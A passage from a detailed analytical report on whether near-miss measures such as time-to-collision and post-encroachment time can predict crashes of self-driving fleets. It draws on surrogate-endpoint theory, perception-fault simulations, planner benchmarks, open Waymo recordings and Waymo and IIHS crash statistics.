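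In driving, crashes correspond to deaths, near misses to blood pressure, and the driver to the treatment. The studies of human drivers support the inequality. But the equation fails in the invented example, where 200 near misses go with 0.09 crashes when the better software drives, compared with the 0.04 expected at the human ratio.

Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. By the same logic, near misses could be a valid surrogate for comparing left-turn bays but not for comparing human drivers to software.

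Research on breast cancer screening can help define a near miss. Researchers wanted to use diagnoses of advanced cancer as a surrogate for deaths. The definition of "advanced" had to be broad enough that the cancers outside it carried very little risk of death, but strict enough that women inside it faced the same risk whether or not they had been screened. Similarly, a near-miss threshold should be loose enough that few crashes happen without first crossing it, and strict enough that each near miss is equally dangerous whether a person or software is driving. If the car's software calculates time-to-collision, no threshold can meet the first requirement for an object the software never detects.

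A treatment can improve the surrogate and still make the outcome worse. Heart attack survivors with more irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress those beats. The drugs did suppress them, but in a trial of two of the drugs, 63 of 755 patients taking them died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, called this the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur even with surrogates that meet several formal definitions of a good one. The software that misses more objects is an example, because it has fewer near misses and more crashes.

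*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how the surrogate paradox arises. The treatment may do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as when software hits an object it did not detect. Something unmeasured may cause both the surrogate and the outcome, as carelessness might cause both hard braking and falling asleep at the wheel. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in some patients while harming others, much as software might have fewer close calls with cars but hit more cyclists.

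A surrogate can still be useful when some harm bypasses it. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* considers a cancer drug with a lethal side effect. Better surrogate results can still go with longer survival if the side effect is unrelated to how well the drug works on the tumour, but they may not if the side effect grows with the benefit. Near misses would likewise remain a useful measure for a fleet with a constant rate of crashes from undetected objects, because a fall in near misses would still mean a fall in total crashes. The measure could mislead if a change reduced near misses but increased undetected objects.

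Detection software treats an object as real only when its confidence passes a set threshold. If engineers raise that threshold, the car stops less often for things that aren't there, and vehicles behind it have fewer near misses. But the car will also fail to detect more real objects.

### Objects that the software misses

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that time-to-collision does not distinguish the consequences of missing an object from those of detecting a phantom one. It proposes measuring phantom detections by the speed the car loses in response, and missed objects by the peak braking they would demand. On two public data sets, between 65% and 93% of the errors were too minor to matter by the paper's thresholds. Counting every detection error would therefore be a poor substitute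 for counting near misses.

General accuracy scores can stay high even when a self-driving car misses a serious hazard. In an example from *EPSM* (2025), a car approaching a junction failed to detect another vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. The standard detection score stayed between 0.76 and 0.93, while a score designed to reflect danger fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames.

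Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how well a proximity measure detects perception faults. They ran 18,356 simulations of a self-driving car crossing a junction without traffic lights while other cars drove across its path. In about half the runs, they corrupted the information passed from the car's perception system to its controls. Without faults, the car's closest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 m.

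| Fault | Odds of a collision, relative to no fault | Fall in average closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.9 | 1.85 m |
| Positions rotated | 2.5 | 1.72 m |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 | 1.60 m |
| Delayed information | 1.8 | 1.11 m |
| Positions shifted | 1.5 (not significant) | 1.52 m |

Every fault reduced the closest distance, so an analyst who watched only distance would have known that something was wrong but badly misjudged how wrong. Missing a vehicle raised the odds of a collision the most but reduced the distance less than four of the other five faults did. When the fault concerned the third car in the crossing traffic, the distance fell by 1.43 m, which suggests more danger, but the odds of a collision also fell, by about three quarters. That result may be a fluke, since the team compared 17 fault settings with the fault-free runs. All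 of the results also come from one junction. An average distance is a cruder measure than a count of very close passes, which might have ranked the faults better.

### One driver in thousands of cars

In the study of 31,828 truck drivers, researchers could compare those who braked hard often with those who rarely did. Nobody can repeat that comparison with 4,000 robotaxis that run the same software, because they are closer to one driver with a very long record. If some cars have more near misses than others, it is probably because of where and when they drive. To learn whether near misses predict crashes for software, researchers would have to compare different operators or software versions, and there are few operators.

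Shared errors can also cause many crashes at once. Suppose a bad map update has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cause 100 crashes in a day (both figures are invented). The long-run average is one crash a year, but 99 years out of 100 have none, and the near misses in those years don't reveal the risk. Human lapses are mostly independent, so the number of crashes they cause across a city varies less from year to year.

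Sharing software also helps with monitoring. If a car meets a certain confusing situation only once in 10 million miles, its own record will contain very little evidence about it. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week meets the same situation about every two and a half weeks, and once engineers have a fix, they can apply it to every car.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats every software release as a sudden change in the insured risk, whereas the risk from human drivers changes slowly. Its proposed model of claim rates has one term for the software version and another for how that version performs in a particular city, since software trained mainly in Phoenix may perform poorly in San Francisco. The data are limited even without splitting them by software version. Using 648 Waymo crashes over about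 116 million miles, the model gave each city's own record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46 and based the rest of its estimate on the overall pattern.

For the same reason, the operator needs to re-estimate the crash-to-conflict ratio after each release. The better software in the invented example has 0.09 crashes per million miles. At that rate, it would take 1.1 billion miles to record the 100 or so crashes needed for a good estimate, which is more than five years of driving at 4 million miles a week. The operator would have replaced the software many times by then.

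Suppose instead that the operator trusts the old ratio. A release raises the software's threshold for treating a detection as real, so near misses fall from 200 to 180 per million miles, while crashes from undetected objects double from 0.05 to 0.10. Total crashes rise by about half, from 0.09 to 0.136 per million miles. At 4 million miles a week, the operator would see the fall in near misses within a week or two, but would need most of a year to distinguish the rise in crashes from chance.

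Past releases could help an operator judge whether near misses are likely to change in the same direction as crashes. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues use earlier trials of a surrogate to estimate the probability that it will point in the same direction as the true outcome in the next trial. An operator could treat each release as a trial and compare the change in near misses with the change in crashes. This might work for minor crashes, which are fairly common. But even if the two changes are strongly correlated, near misses could still point in the wrong direction when the changes in crashes are small, and most software updates probably make only a small difference to crashes.

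### Planners that optimise the measure

Human drivers don't calculate TTC, but a self-driving car's planner, the part of the software that chooses its path, can. NAVSIM, a public benchmark for planners, scores a planned path over four seconds. *Centaur* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC covers avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC covers staying on the drivable area, EP covers progress and C covers comfort. According to *MomADv2* (2026), the TTC part starts at one and drops to zero if, at any moment in the four seconds, a collision is projected within one second at constant velocity.

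Some developers now train planners to maximise this score. If the other parts stay at their best values, raising the lowest TTC from 0.9 to 1.1 seconds adds five twelfths to the score, but raising it further to 3 seconds adds nothing. A planner trained this way could have many encounters just above one second. A monitor with a one-second threshold would then report hardly any near misses, while one with a 1.5-second threshold might report many.

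Even a planner that keeps TTC high by leaving plenty of room, as it should, can distort crash estimates based on TTC. In the earlier extreme value example, the location is −2.0 seconds and the scale is 0.4 seconds. If the planner never lets TTC fall below 1.5 seconds for anything it detects, a curve that ends at that limit has a shape of −0.8 and an estimated crash probability of zero. This may be right for the encounters that the planner controls. The remaining crashes would all come from objects it doesn't detect and from other drivers who leave it no way to avoid a collision.

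In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied how this kind of training affects planners. They connect the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. The NAVSIM score gives no weight to driving in the right direction. To show the effect, the team built pairs of paths in which one path went an average of 8.8 m the wrong way, and the scores differed by about 0.00002. Training also made some real planners worse at driving in the right direction. ReCogDrive-2B's score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, while its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967 and its planned paths became much more jagged.

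Some gains from training disappeared when the simulator handled the planned path differently. Training raised the score of another planner, Qwen-Drive, from 0.70 to 0.83 when a simulated controller steered the car along the path and smoothed out some of the planned motion. When the simulator moved the car exactly as planned, training lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.40, and the number of times the car left the road rose from 26 to 111.

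This doesn't have to happen. A planner called NoRD improved its score and most of the unscored behaviour, and kept its gains under both ways of moving the car. These are also research planners tested in simulation, not robotaxis in service. Zhu and colleagues did not check whether TTC values clustered just above the limit, so that remains a prediction. Their advice to retest a measure after optimising for it seems right for fleets too, particularly if developers can train on a regulator's near-miss measure.

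### What an outside observer would record

Undetected objects do produce near misses, even if the car has no record of them. A car that can't see pedestrians won't hit every pedestrian who crosses its path. It will pass many of them closely first, and a roadside camera would record a short PET each time. This is the best reason to think that near misses can work for self-driving fleets, but it applies only to some measures:

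| Event | Hard-braking count | Car's own tracks | PET from a roadside camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car detects a pedestrian late and brakes hard | Goes up | Short TTC | Short, unless the car stops and waits |
| Car never detects a pedestrian and narrowly misses them | No change | No value | Short |
| Car brakes hard for a phantom | Goes up | Short TTC | No value |

The simulated junction results offer some support. Nascimento and colleagues measured distances from the simulator's record of every vehicle's position, so errors in the car's perception could not distort the measurements. Even when the car missed vehicles, more than nine runs in ten ended without a collision, so most of the 1.42 m fall in average distance must have come from closer passes rather than crashes.

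*AutoDrive-P³* (2026) lists NAVSIM results for a planner that has no camera or lidar and uses only data on its own car's motion. It lost 7 points out of 100 on collisions and 16.4 on time-to-collision, while the recorded human drivers lost none on either. Driving without sensing its surroundings therefore produced only about twice as many close calls as collisions.

Simple geometry gives a similar answer. Suppose a car 2 m wide and 5 m long is driving at 10 m/s, a pedestrian half a metre wide is crossing its path at 1.4 m/s, and neither reacts to the other. The pedestrian takes 1.8 seconds to clear the car's path, and the car takes about half a second to clear the pedestrian's, so they collide if the pedestrian arrives within a window of about 2.3 seconds. They have a near miss, with a PET below 2 seconds, if the pedestrian arrives up to 2 seconds before or after that window, which is 4 seconds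 in all. If their timing is random, there are therefore fewer than two near misses per collision.

Real pedestrians watch for cars, which turns many would-be collisions into near misses. If they avoid 19 out of 20, and the number of lucky passes stays the same, there are about 34 near misses for every collision. In the invented example, 0.05 crashes from undetected objects would then come with about 1.7 near misses per million miles. Adding those to the other 200 would raise the total by less than 1%, too little to notice. But a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about seven of these near misses a week, compared with one such crash every five weeks. If the observer separately counted close passes in which the car didn't respond, they would reveal the fault much sooner than crashes would, provided that the observer covered enough of the fleet's driving.

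Roadside cameras cover only a few places, so the observer might have to ride in the car. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that checking for missed and phantom objects requires a redundant source of sensor data. An operator could also run different detection software on stored recordings, but software trained on the same examples might miss the same pedestrians.

A car that fails to detect a truck stopped in its own lane is less likely to avoid a collision by luck, so there may be no close passes to count, as with the sleeping driver and the queue. If the software detects the truck at the last moment, the car would brake hard, and even its own records would show that. An outside observer would have the least warning of a fault that makes the software miss a stationary object completely.

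## Near misses in trajectories recorded around self-driving cars

A self-driving car tracks the road users it detects, usually about ten times a second, so its logs contain the trajectories needed to calculate near-miss measures. Operators keep nearly all of these logs private. Waymo and a few other developers have released short recordings, mainly for research on predicting traffic, and safety researchers have used them to measure near misses. Many of the results describe the human drivers recorded nearby rather than the self-driving cars.

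### What the open recordings contain

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the most widely used set, has about 574 hours of driving from six US cities, split into 103,354 clips of 20 seconds each. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, that is about 11,500 miles, which Waymo's fleet now drives in half an hour. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, point out that Waymo has added no new driving since it released the set in 2021. Later versions only added details, such as better maps, to the same clips, so the driving software recorded in them is more than five years old.

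Short clips cut encounters off, so if a car starts closing on a queue two seconds before the clip ends, its lowest recorded TTC will be too high. It is also impossible to calculate near misses per mile from clips that a developer chose for their interesting traffic. The former developer Argo AI deliberately favoured unusual behaviour when choosing clips for Argoverse 2, a similar dataset. Anis and colleagues, who used it for their Miami study, warn that their results apply to traffic already in a risky state, not to average driving.

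The released tracks also differ from what the car perceived at the time. Waymo processes each recording afterwards with software that uses both earlier and later frames to work out where an object was. If the car recognised a cyclist only one second before passing close by, the software may be able to use later, clearer frames to extend the cyclist's track back several seconds. The data would then show the close pass but not the late recognition. An operator could compare the two versions to look for objects that the car recognised late or not at all, but outside researchers have only the corrected version.

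If neither version contains the cyclist, the log shows no near miss, however close the car came. Another car in the fleet or a roadside camera might have recorded it, but nobody would know from the first car's log to check those recordings.

The processing also smooths the tracks. Zhang and colleagues argue that this removes sudden braking, which would make measures of evasive action too low. About 72% of the traffic-light states are missing or unknown, so an analyst often can't tell who had the right of way. Comparing counts between studies is even harder, because the studies use different definitions and thresholds. In *Ozone*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) try to fix this by converting Waymo's data and 11 other datasets to one format and calculating conflicts in all of them with the same code.

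### Extreme value models fitted to the clips

In 2024 Anis and colleagues fitted extreme value models to two minutes of Waymo recordings from 2019, made up of two 20-second clips each from San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They treated each pair of vehicles as a block, and 422 pairs had a TTC below 3 seconds at some point. Few of these pairs can have included the Waymo. Among 60 vehicles including the Waymo, for example, only 59 of the 1,770 possible pairs include it. The models therefore mostly measured risk between human drivers near a Waymo.

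Crash estimates from these models can be far too high. The simplest version for San Francisco has a location of about −2.5 seconds, a scale of 0.43 seconds and a shape of 0.30, which the extreme value formula converts to a 3.4% chance of a crash per pair. The two clips contain 153 pairs, so the model implies about five crashes in 40 seconds. The team preferred a more elaborate version, which fitted better but still predicted too many of the most severe near misses. Across the six sites, it predicted about 22 with a TTC below half a second, compared with 15 in the data.

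The study represented each vehicle as a circle, which may be part of the problem. A circle that covers the length of a typical car in these clips, about 4.8 m, is wider than a lane, so two cars driving normally in neighbouring lanes could seem about to collide. The team had no crash records to check the estimates against, because Waymo had removed the dates and exact locations.

The Miami study from 2025 used rectangles instead. It also added near misses with kerbs and medians, which earlier models of this kind had mostly left out even though many severe crashes involve a vehicle leaving the road. Each of the 28 sites had between about nine minutes and one hour of 11-second clips. This model, too, covers all the vehicles that the cars filmed. Anis and colleagues use "crash occurrence risk" to mean the probability that TTC falls below a chosen threshold, so it is the risk of a severe near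 miss rather than of a crash.

Some of the Miami tracks look doubtful because the accelerations of two vehicles in a pair differ by as much as 23 m/s², about three times the hardest braking a car can manage on a dry road. The study's version of TTC assumes that each vehicle keeps its current acceleration, so an error in acceleration directly changes the result.

In *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, engineers in Sweden, compared extreme value estimates from two kinds of measure. Measures based on the point at which a collision becomes unavoidable gave more robust estimates than measures based on the collision itself.

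The formula for DRAC suggests why. A following car that can brake at 8 m/s² can no longer brake in time to avoid the car ahead once its TTC falls below $\Delta v/16$ seconds, where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed in m/s. That limit is 0.125 seconds at a closing speed of 2 m/s and 1.25 seconds at 20 m/s. But a curve fitted to TTC alone places a TTC of one second equally close to a crash at both speeds.

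Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, then applied the method to a field test of 250,000 km (about 155,000 miles). They found the estimated rate of rear-end collisions reasonable compared with an estimate from crash statistics. This is the most encouraging result for extreme value models here, although "reasonable" is a loose standard and near-miss measures work best for rear-end collisions.

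### How people drive around self-driving cars

Near misses around a self-driving car depend partly on how other people drive near it. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites two earlier studies, Rahmati et al. (2019) and Wen et al. (2022), which found that people followed a self-driving car more closely than a human-driven one. Wen's team used Waymo's open recordings. In both studies, the risk came from the human driver following, though the self-driving car would be the one hit from behind.

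Sharma (2019), in *Analyzing Crash Potential in Mixed Traffic with Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, had 48 people follow a lead car to stop signs in a driving simulator. The participants had more high-risk near-crashes behind a "self-driving" leader that braked at a constant rate than behind one that copied experienced human drivers. The worst leader braked at 3.25 m/s², just past the threshold for hard braking in Google's study of road segments. Sharma scripted the leader's braking, so the experiment tested a style of braking rather than real self-driving software. A robotaxi that slows more gently might not have the same effect.

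Alhuraish and colleagues searched 25,906 Waymo clips of about nine seconds each, 65 hours in total, for human drivers cutting in front of another car. They compared cut-ins in front of the Waymo with cut-ins in front of nearby human-driven cars.

| | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins found | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap on entering the lane | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
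| Gap below 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap below 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 14.4 m/s | 10.5 m/s |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 1.9 m/s | 1.1 m/s |

With a threshold of 10 m, people seem to take more risks in front of the Waymo, but with a threshold of 5 m they seem to take fewer. Alhuraish and colleagues emphasise the first result and suggest that some drivers exploit the Waymo's cautious driving. Speed doesn't explain the whole difference, because the median gap was still 1.7 m shorter in front of the Waymo when they compared cars at similar speeds. They also concede that short gaps may be easier to take if the Waymo leaves more room ahead.

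People may also have cut in front of the Waymo more often than in front of the average car around it. Alhuraish and colleagues attribute the larger number of cut-ins in front of human-driven cars partly to the room the Waymo keeps. But each clip has only one Waymo, while the other group includes all other cars within 75 m. The Waymo had more cut-ins per car if there were more than 4.5 human-driven cars per clip on average, as there easily could be in city traffic.

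TTC is almost useless for cut-ins. In 91% of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo, the car cutting in was at least as fast as the Waymo, so TTC was undefined. The danger is that the car then brakes. In one example, the gap was 7.6 m and TTC was 2.5 seconds when the car entered the lane. The car kept slowing, and by the time it finished merging, TTC had fallen to 1.1 seconds, which an analyst who recorded TTC only on entry would have missed.

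PICUD, which assumes that both cars brake to a stop, gives a value for every cut-in. At the median values in the table, if both cars brake at 6 m/s² and the following car reacts in one second, a human-driven car stops 1.9 m short of the car that cut in, while a Waymo hits it (a PICUD of −0.6 m). If the Waymo's software reacts in half a second, the Waymo stops 5.6 m short. Whether cut-ins are more dangerous in front of Waymos than in front of human drivers therefore depends mostly on how fast the software reacts.

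The exact numbers need some caution. The median of the smallest distance during the whole lane change is 12.1 m, which is larger than the median gap on entering the lane. That should be impossible if the study measured both the same way. The paper also describes the faster cars as closing on the Waymo, but they were ahead of it and pulling away.

How closely a self-driving car follows the car ahead depends on its software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 120 test runs in which Autoware, an open-source driving system, followed a lead car. While cruising, it was never less than 5.5 seconds behind. In the median run, its closest approach was 8.5 seconds, which is 85 m at 10 m/s. The study counts up to 2.2 seconds as normal for people. Autoware would have hardly any near misses with the car ahead, but it would leave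 room for several cars to cut in.

There is much less evidence about pedestrians. Both studies by Anis and colleagues left out pedestrians and cyclists, who are the most vulnerable in a collision. Alozi and Hussein (2022), in *Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions*, built extreme value models from actual conflicts between self-driving cars and pedestrians, so their work does concern the risk from the self-driving car itself.

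### Watching robotaxis from outside

In January 2023, Zhang and colleagues followed Waymo's driverless taxis around Phoenix and Chandler, Arizona, in a helicopter and filmed them with an 8K camera instead of relying on the cars' own sensors. Each flight covered about 12 miles of road. They extracted the trajectories of the taxis and the traffic around them from the footage, then compared the taxis' driving with Waymo's open dataset.

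When a light turned green, the robotaxis crossed the start line about 2 seconds after the human-driven car ahead of them. That was quicker than any of the 169 comparable starts in the open dataset, although the helicopter team recorded only seven robotaxi starts. The team also examined 38 occasions when a robotaxi slowed to a stop behind another car, and five were very unlike the stops in the open dataset. The open dataset had too few short headways and too little sharp braking, so near-miss estimates from it may be too low for the robotaxis now on the road.

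Newer software is one likely reason the robotaxis started significantly faster in the helicopter video than in the open clips. Human drivers did not, so processing alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But the clips may distort human driving as well. The second driver in a queue took 2.9 seconds to follow the first in Waymo's data, compared with 2.3 seconds in an older study that used traffic cameras at three US intersections. Zhang and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of software, location and processing.

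Their statistical tests make the overall difference look more certain than it is. They compared each of the 38 stops with each of 775 stops from the open dataset and treated the resulting 29,450 comparisons as independent, although a few unusual stops could affect thousands of them.

The team didn't calculate TTC or PET, but the video was probably accurate enough to do so for many encounters. The measured gap between two vehicles was typically off by about 1.5 m, which would put the TTC between 1.7 and 2.3 seconds for a 10 m gap closing at 5 m/s. The bigger problem is quantity, since nobody can keep a helicopter above a fleet for millions of miles. Drones are cheaper, but their batteries limit them to short campaigns. Salah and colleagues describe a study that used a swarm of drones to measure TTC and PET at two junctions in Manchester, England.

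Fixed street cameras can record continuously, and software is making the video easier to search. In *AgenticConflictLens*, Khalili, Moshfeghi and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for conflicts an analyst has described in ordinary language. They tested it on 96 hours of video from Bellevue and New York City. The system found conflicts with an F1 score of 0.84 in Bellevue and 0.80 in New York while inspecting only about a tenth of the video. They did not look for robotaxis, but a city could try the same approach at junctions that robotaxis use.

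Catching rare faults this way would take many cameras. If a camera covers 0.05 miles of road and 1,000 robotaxis pass it every day, it would record about 18,000 miles of robotaxi driving a year. In the previous section's invented example, near misses with objects that the software never detected happened about 1.7 times per million miles. At that rate, one camera would record such a near miss about every 32 years, and a thousand cameras would record one about every 12 days. Cameras near busy crossings would probably record them more often. Catching more common near misses, such as those caused by cars cutting in, would take far fewer cameras.

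### Checking estimates against later crashes

None of these studies compared its near-miss estimate with the later crashes of the same self-driving fleet. Without that comparison, which is the main missing test, the case for using near misses to predict a fleet's crashes rests on evidence from human drivers and on the models' assumptions.

The 250,000 km (155,000-mile) field test came closest, but Åsljung and colleagues compared their estimate with one from crash statistics, not with what later happened to the same vehicles. The test involved too little driving to make the second comparison practical. At the crash rates in Google's California data, that distance would produce only one or two police-reported crashes of any kind.

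Åsljung's *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* also proposes using extreme value estimates to monitor self-driving cars after their release. In a fictional development case, the monitor greatly reduced the driving done with an unsafe function, compared with waiting to count actual events. Because the case is fictional, it can't show whether near misses track crashes, only how much sooner a monitor would react if they do.

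Waymo has published part of what a real test would need. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix. It analyses every actual contact and every contact that occurred only in "what if" simulations. These contacts measure the Waymo vehicles' own risk across all of the driving, rather than in selected clips. None of them, real or simulated, was a single-vehicle crash in which the car left the road, hit a fixed object or rolled over. Such crashes account for 27% of US road deaths. A natural follow-up would test whether the simulated contacts predicted the rate and types of Waymo's crashes over its next tens of millions of miles.

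An operator as large as Waymo could run a new test quickly. The insurance pricing model described earlier used 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles. At that rate, driving 4 million miles a week would produce about 22 crashes weekly, or 100 in four or five weeks, enough to estimate the crash rate to within about 20%. The operator would have to publish its prediction before the crashes happened, with a separate figure for each type of crash, and repeat the test over several software releases. Nearly all of the crashes would be minor, so even an accurate prediction would be only weak evidence that near misses predict deaths and serious injuries.

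## What robotaxi crash records show

Crash records can be used to test an assumption behind near-miss estimates, though they contain no near misses and so can't show whether those estimates predict a fleet's later crashes. Applying ratios from human driving to a self-driving fleet assumes that its crashes have the same make-up as human drivers' crashes, with the same shares of rear-end collisions and serious injuries. Waymo's cars have now had enough crashes to check this.

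### Waymo's count and its human benchmark

On 24 September, Waymo (2026) announced its safety results for the 271.3 million rider-only miles it had driven by the end of June. Multiplying its published crash rates by that mileage gives roughly these totals:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported an injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
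| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The benchmark is an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic volumes from the counties where it operates, and keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense neighbourhoods have more crashes per mile.

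Drivers also fail to report many crashes to the police. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 696 injury crashes and the reduction 74%. Waymo has no good estimate of underreporting for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, so it doesn't correct those benchmarks.

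The benchmark injury crash rate varies between cities far more than Waymo's does. Waymo had between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in each of its five areas, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This mostly explains why the reduction is 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles.

Waymo supplies the mileage, files the crash reports and calculates the benchmark. Leaving out an injury crash would be risky because federal rules require the company to report it. Waymo takes the serious-injury count from police reports. Anyone can download the files and repeat the calculations, but Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and outside researchers have to rely on the company's figure.

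### The insurance institute's count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study mentioned at the start of the report, accounted for underreporting by removing trivial crashes from the robotaxi total rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from mid-2021 to the end of 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 22%.

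That left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the same urban areas, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The team's judgements were subjective, but they fit other evidence about the crashes. The police were involved in 68% of the crashes the team rated as reportable, 42% of those it was unsure about and 16% of the rest.

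The two studies agree on injuries almost to the percentage point, partly by coincidence. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. The 32% correction explains only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, because the IIHS team used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most.

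Pairing the less favourable figure from each study gives a rough lower bound on the difference. Waymo's own count of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 55% below the IIHS figure of 1.49 for human drivers. I therefore trust the finding that Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes, but not any particular percentage.

Neither benchmark adjusts for time of day. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that is because robotaxis do more of their driving late at night, when human crash rates are higher, both studies understate Waymo's advantage.

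The IIHS study is a separate analysis, but its mileage and crash descriptions came from Waymo. Teoh and Kidd had also written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers.

### The mix of crash types

Waymo also sorts the injury crashes by type:

| Type of injury crash | Benchmark | Waymo | Share of benchmark | Share of Waymo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 39% | 8% |
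| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 17% | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 9% | 4% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 7% | 1% |
| Side contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 7% | 7% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 6% | 5% |
| Secondary, following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 5% | 13% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 4% | 4% |
| Other types | 54 | 18 | 5% | 10% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's crashes (88 of 182), compared with about 17% of the human-driver benchmark (169 of 1,023). Chance would move Waymo's share by only about 7 points either way. Waymo has 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes than human drivers would, but 96% fewer crashes at intersections, so front-to-rear crashes make up more of its total.

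Waymo's figures to December 2025 already showed a smaller reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes (44% below the benchmark) than in intersection crashes (96% below). Airbag crashes, which don't depend on anyone's complaint, have a similar mix. Front-to-rear crashes are 13% of airbag crashes in the benchmark and about 43% of Waymo's, so passengers complaining of sore necks after a light bump don't explain the pattern.

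The IIHS data don't show the same surplus of rear-end crashes, though. Front-to-rear crashes make up 30% of Waymo's total in that data and 31% of the human total. The sample is small, with 19 such crashes, and it covers crashes of every severity. Waymo's benchmark is also weighted towards dense streets, where human drivers have many intersection crashes, which makes every other type look rarer among humans. So the surplus is clear for injuries and airbags measured against Waymo's benchmark, but it may not hold for police-reportable crashes in general.

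Jang avoided the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, so the study could include every US operator. It compared 828 of the operators' crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a federal sample of police-reported crashes for human drivers. A language model sorted the companies' crash descriptions into the federal crash types. Jang then repeated the comparison under several definitions of a reportable crash and of driverless operation, and accepted a difference only if it held under all of them.

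Two differences survived. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human crashes, between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large. For single-vehicle crashes, the share was between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large. The single-vehicle result is firmer. The turning result relies on the language model's sorting, and a cruder check that used only the recorded vehicle movements could not confirm it once Jang had matched the human crashes to the conditions in which robotaxis drive. A surplus of rear-end crashes did not survive.

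Some apparent differences came from how fleets operate. When Jang counted any crash with a tow as serious, backing crashes looked ten times too common among robotaxis. But operators tow a robotaxi whenever it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained.

### Striking and being struck

The studies agree much more closely on which vehicle does the striking in rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, with two cases in 50 million miles. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often than into a human-driven car, but with only 13 cases, the 95% interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. Across all operators, Jang found that self-driving cars struck another vehicle from behind 12 times for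 every 100 times they were struck from behind. Human drivers must do both about equally often, because every two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car.

This explains why Waymo had about half as many front-to-rear crashes as the benchmark. A fleet that never rear-ended anyone but was rear-ended as often as any other car would have about 85 such crashes, half the benchmark's 169. Waymo had 88. At Jang's ratio, its cars were struck in about 79 of them and did the striking in 9 or 10.

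On these figures, drivers run into the back of a Waymo about as often as they run into the back of other cars. That estimate depends on the correction for underreporting. Without it, the benchmark would contain about 57 struck cars, and Waymo's 79 would be nearly 40% more. The airbag counts, which Waymo left uncorrected, show about 30 struck Waymos against 28 or 29 cars in the benchmark. My best guess is still that the rates are about the same, but the records can't rule out that robotaxis' braking leads to somewhat more or somewhat fewer rear-end crashes.

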